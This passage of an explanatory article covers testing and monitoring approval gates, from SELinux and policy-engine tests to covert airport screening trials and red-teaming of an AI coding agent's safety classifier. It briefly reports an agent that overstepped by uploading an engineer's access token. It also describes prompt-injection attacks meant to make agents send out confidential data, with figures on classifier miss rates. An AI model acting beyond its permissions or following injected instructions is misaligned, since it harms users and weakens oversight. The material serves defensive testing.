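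The log also can't show how people and agents behave once the gate refuses them. Suppose SELinux's rules forbid a program to read a folder or any of the 100 files in it. In enforcing mode, the program may stop at the folder, which produces one denial. In permissive mode, it continues and produces a denial for the folder and one for each file. The permissive log can also leave out violations, because it records only the first of several identical ones. According to the Fedora Project, which develops a version of Linux, SELinux doesn't log certain expected denials unless an administrator asks for them, so the cause of a failure can be missing from the log. Even if the log is clean, some programs may fail once SELinux starts enforcing.

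An invoice agent whose payment is refused might give up, ask the clerk, or split the payment into two smaller ones. A clerk who receives 50 complaints a month might start overriding every refusal. Neither reaction can occur while all payments go through, so the manufacturer has to begin refusing payments on a small scale, for example with one group of suppliers for a month. Red Hat's *SELinux states and modes* explains that administrators can similarly make a single program's rules permissive while SELinux keeps enforcing the rules for the rest of the system.

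A trial can also last too long if nobody remembers to end it. Google Cloud's *Auditing using constraints* recommends changing rules from "deny" to "warn" or "dryrun" during migrations such as platform upgrades. This prevents a faulty rule from disrupting the upgrade but turns the gate into a monitor. The change therefore needs an expiry time, like any other bypass.

### Testing the refusals

When a gate refuses about six payments in a thousand, ordinary use hardly tests its refusals. Three kinds of test can check them deliberately.

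**Unit tests** give a rule a made-up action and compare its decision with the correct one. Open Policy Agent has a command for running them, and the example in ManKier's *opa-test* includes one test that Bob can read his own record and another that Alice cannot read it. Both kinds are needed, because a rule that permits nothing would pass every test that expects a refusal. For the 30-day rule, the manufacturer would test accounts that are 29 and 30 days old, one with tomorrow's registration date, and one with no date. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Testing*, the tool can also report coverage, which shows the parts of a rule that the tests have run but not that the rule lacks a condition for a forged invoice.

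**Fault injection** means breaking something on purpose to see what the gate does. The manufacturer could stop the fraud model, make it answer in 11 seconds when the limit is ten, or leave a held payment unanswered all afternoon. In each case, no money should leave, someone should receive the alarm, and each held payment should go out only once after the repair. Testers need to observe these results because defaults differ between products. Kubernetes' own admission policies fail closed by default, whereas Open Policy Agent's *Failing Closed* describes Gatekeeper as failing open and relying on a later audit to find what got through.

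Gatekeeper runs several copies of its checking service, so stopping one copy tests only whether the others take over. A test of the failure setting has to stop them all, as the failure of a shared power supply or network switch might. If the gate fails closed, the test should also include the emergency procedure. For Gatekeeper, that means deleting the webhook's configuration, but a program that automatically restores deleted settings can undo this. It is better to discover this on a test system. iximiuz Labs' *Incident replay* lets engineers practice recovery in an exercise based on an outage in which Kubernetes rejected even the changes needed to fix it.

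**Planted violations** are harmless copies of actions the gate should refuse. For example, someone outside the finance department could email the manufacturer a forged invoice with a new account number and check which steps it passes. Unlike a unit test, this tests the mailbox, the agent, the gate and the clerk together. The test payment needs a mark so that the component holding the bank credentials can recognise it and drop it, even if everyone has approved it. No other part of the pipeline should be able to recognise the payment, or the test would measure how the gate treats tests rather than real fraud. The mark must never cause a payment to be released, since a fraudster who copied it could then bypass the gate.

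A company's own incidents are a good source of planted violations. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents overstepped. In one case, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a company computing cluster.

### Planted weapons at airport checkpoints

In 2015, the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security ran the best-known planted tests of a gate by sending people through airport checkpoints with hidden items. The aim was to find out how often a weapon got through. The ordinary records of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is part of the department, could not show this because hardly any of the more than 1.8 million passengers it screened each day were terrorists.

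Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, reported for ABC News that the screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. That is a miss rate of 96%, with a confidence interval from about 88% to 99% if the tests were independent. The count comes from unnamed officials briefed on the results, and the government has not confirmed it. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing* (2015), the inspector general's public summary, says even the number of tests is classified or otherwise restricted. The ABC article mentions "dozens" of airports, but Roth (2015), in *TSA*, the inspector general's testimony to Congress, puts the number at eight. Roth did call the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across every airport.

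The tests measured how often the whole checkpoint missed an item that someone was trying to hide. According to Roth, the failures involved technology, procedures and human error. In one case reported by ABC, a metal detector sounded an alarm, but the screener who patted down the tester missed a fake bomb taped to his back. This would have counted as a success in a test of the metal detector alone.

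The choice of testers also affects how to interpret a failure. In 2013, the TSA's head described the agency's own testers as "super terrorists" who knew its exact procedures, which made the failures they exposed easier to excuse. Roth's testers were auditors without special knowledge or training.

The published information can't show how often the checkpoints stopped harmless passengers, or how likely a real attacker was to be caught in some other way. It also can't show whether the checkpoints later improved, which only another round of tests can establish. Repeat tests had already proved worthwhile for checked-baggage screening. The inspector general's 2014 report found no improvement since the 2009 report, although the TSA had invested over $550 million in that screening in between.

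### Finding, fixing and retesting

Telling the developer which attacks got through helps them fix the gate, but testers can't use the same attacks to check the repair, because the developer may have fixed only those cases. Testers can instead check it with a separate set of attacks that the developer never sees.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, used such a held-out set in a two-week test of Claude Code's auto mode. It planted failures in records of real coding sessions and checked whether the classifier would have blocked them. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) reports that Apollo also used existing sets of test cases and attacks that adapted to the classifier. Apollo then gave Anthropic successful attacks and recommendations. Anthropic's main change was to give the classifier more context, such as whether a software project is public and whether it contains unsaved work.

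On the held-out attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those previously missed but missed about 2% of those previously caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across the shared and held-out sets together fell from 12% to 7%. These figures are roughly consistent. Of 1,000 attacks, the old classifier would have missed 120. The new one would catch 60 of these but miss about 18 of the other 880, for a total of 78 misses, or nearly 8%.

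The held-out result is good evidence that the repair works on attacks Anthropic had not seen, though the combined figure includes attacks it had seen. Anthropic doesn't report whether the changes increased false blocks. It warns that 7% is not the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

The exercise also exposed questions that the specification has to answer. Apollo asks whether a gate should step in when an agent makes a risky change or only when the agent runs or publishes it, what counts as a user's authorisation, and which destinations are safe for which data. Testing can't settle these questions, because testers need the answers to decide whether the gate missed an action.

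Apollo expects to repeat such tests when a developer releases a new version of its classifier, or when the AI models the classifier monitors become riskier. The manufacturer should likewise retest its gate after replacing the invoice agent, even if the gate hasn't changed.

### No success in 720 attempts

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads could make the agent do something harmful, such as sending out confidential data. The firm wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic didn't receive, and ran each one ten times on each of three Claude models. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded.

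A result of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

For 720 attempts, the limit is about 0.4%. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of a clean result would have been less than 5%.

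The attempts were probably not independent, though, because each scenario ran ten times, and a model that detects a trick once may detect it every time. If all ten runs of a scenario always end the same way, the test provides only 72 independent results and the limit rises to about 4%. For weaker correlations, a common approximation divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, which gives a limit of about 2.3%.

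Even this limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models it reported on. An attacker who could practise on the model and gate that a company uses might do better.

The result is also weak evidence about auto mode as a gate, because the attacks rarely worked without it. With permission checks off, they succeeded on average in 0.09% of attempts against Anthropic's latest models, or two in 2,160 if that average covers the same three models. The test was more informative about OpenAI's Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which correspond to 137 and 42 successes out of 720 attempts each. Auto-review therefore seems to have prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has since changed Auto-review,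 and the test used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection, without the safeguards in either company's browser product.

To measure a gate separately from its agent, testers have to show it dangerous actions directly, as Apollo did. The manufacturer would submit forged payments to the gate instead of hoping that a forged email will fool the agent. By the same formula, the gate would have to stop about 300 forged payments in a row before the manufacturer could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of frauds of that kind.

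### Signs that a gate still works

A gate that passed its tests in January may have stopped working by June because someone added an exception or the clerk no longer reads the screen. Five measurements taken during daily use can reveal this.

| Measure | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|
| Refusals per 1,000 payments | A fall towards zero may mean the check isn't running. A sharp rise may mean an attack or a supplier with a new invoice format. |
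| Share of refusals overridden | A rise may mean more false blocks, or an override that has become a habit. |
| Time spent bypassed, and the payments made meanwhile | Any bypass without a logged reason, or one that outlasts its expiry. |
| Decision time | A clerk who takes three seconds hasn't phoned the supplier. A model that takes nine is close to its ten-second limit. |
| Share of planted frauds caught | A fall means the gate or the clerk is getting worse, or the planted frauds have become harder. |

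Software can collect most of these automatically. Kubernetes' pod security check keeps separate counts of the requests it evaluated, those it exempted and the errors that prevented a normal evaluation. The exemption count is particularly useful because the check doesn't refuse exempt requests, warn about them or record them in the audit log.

A company can calculate when a lack of refusals becomes suspicious. The manufacturer's gate should refuse about 2.4 of the 400 payments on an average day. The chance of a day without any refusals is about 9%, so one such day is only weak evidence of a fault. The chance of three in a row is less than 0.1%, so an alarm set at that point would rarely go off if the gate were working properly.

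A normal number of refusals doesn't prove that the gate catches fraud, because most refused payments are honest. A detector that could no longer recognise fraud could still refuse two or three payments a day. Only planted frauds and real ones discovered later would reveal the change, and real frauds can take weeks to discover.

Planting frauds produces a result sooner. If the manufacturer plants two a week and the gate and clerk together catch them all, it takes about 15 weeks to show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 10%. Planting one a day would be faster, but the clerk would see more fake frauds than real ones and might check more carefully than usual. The result would still be valid while the planting continued.
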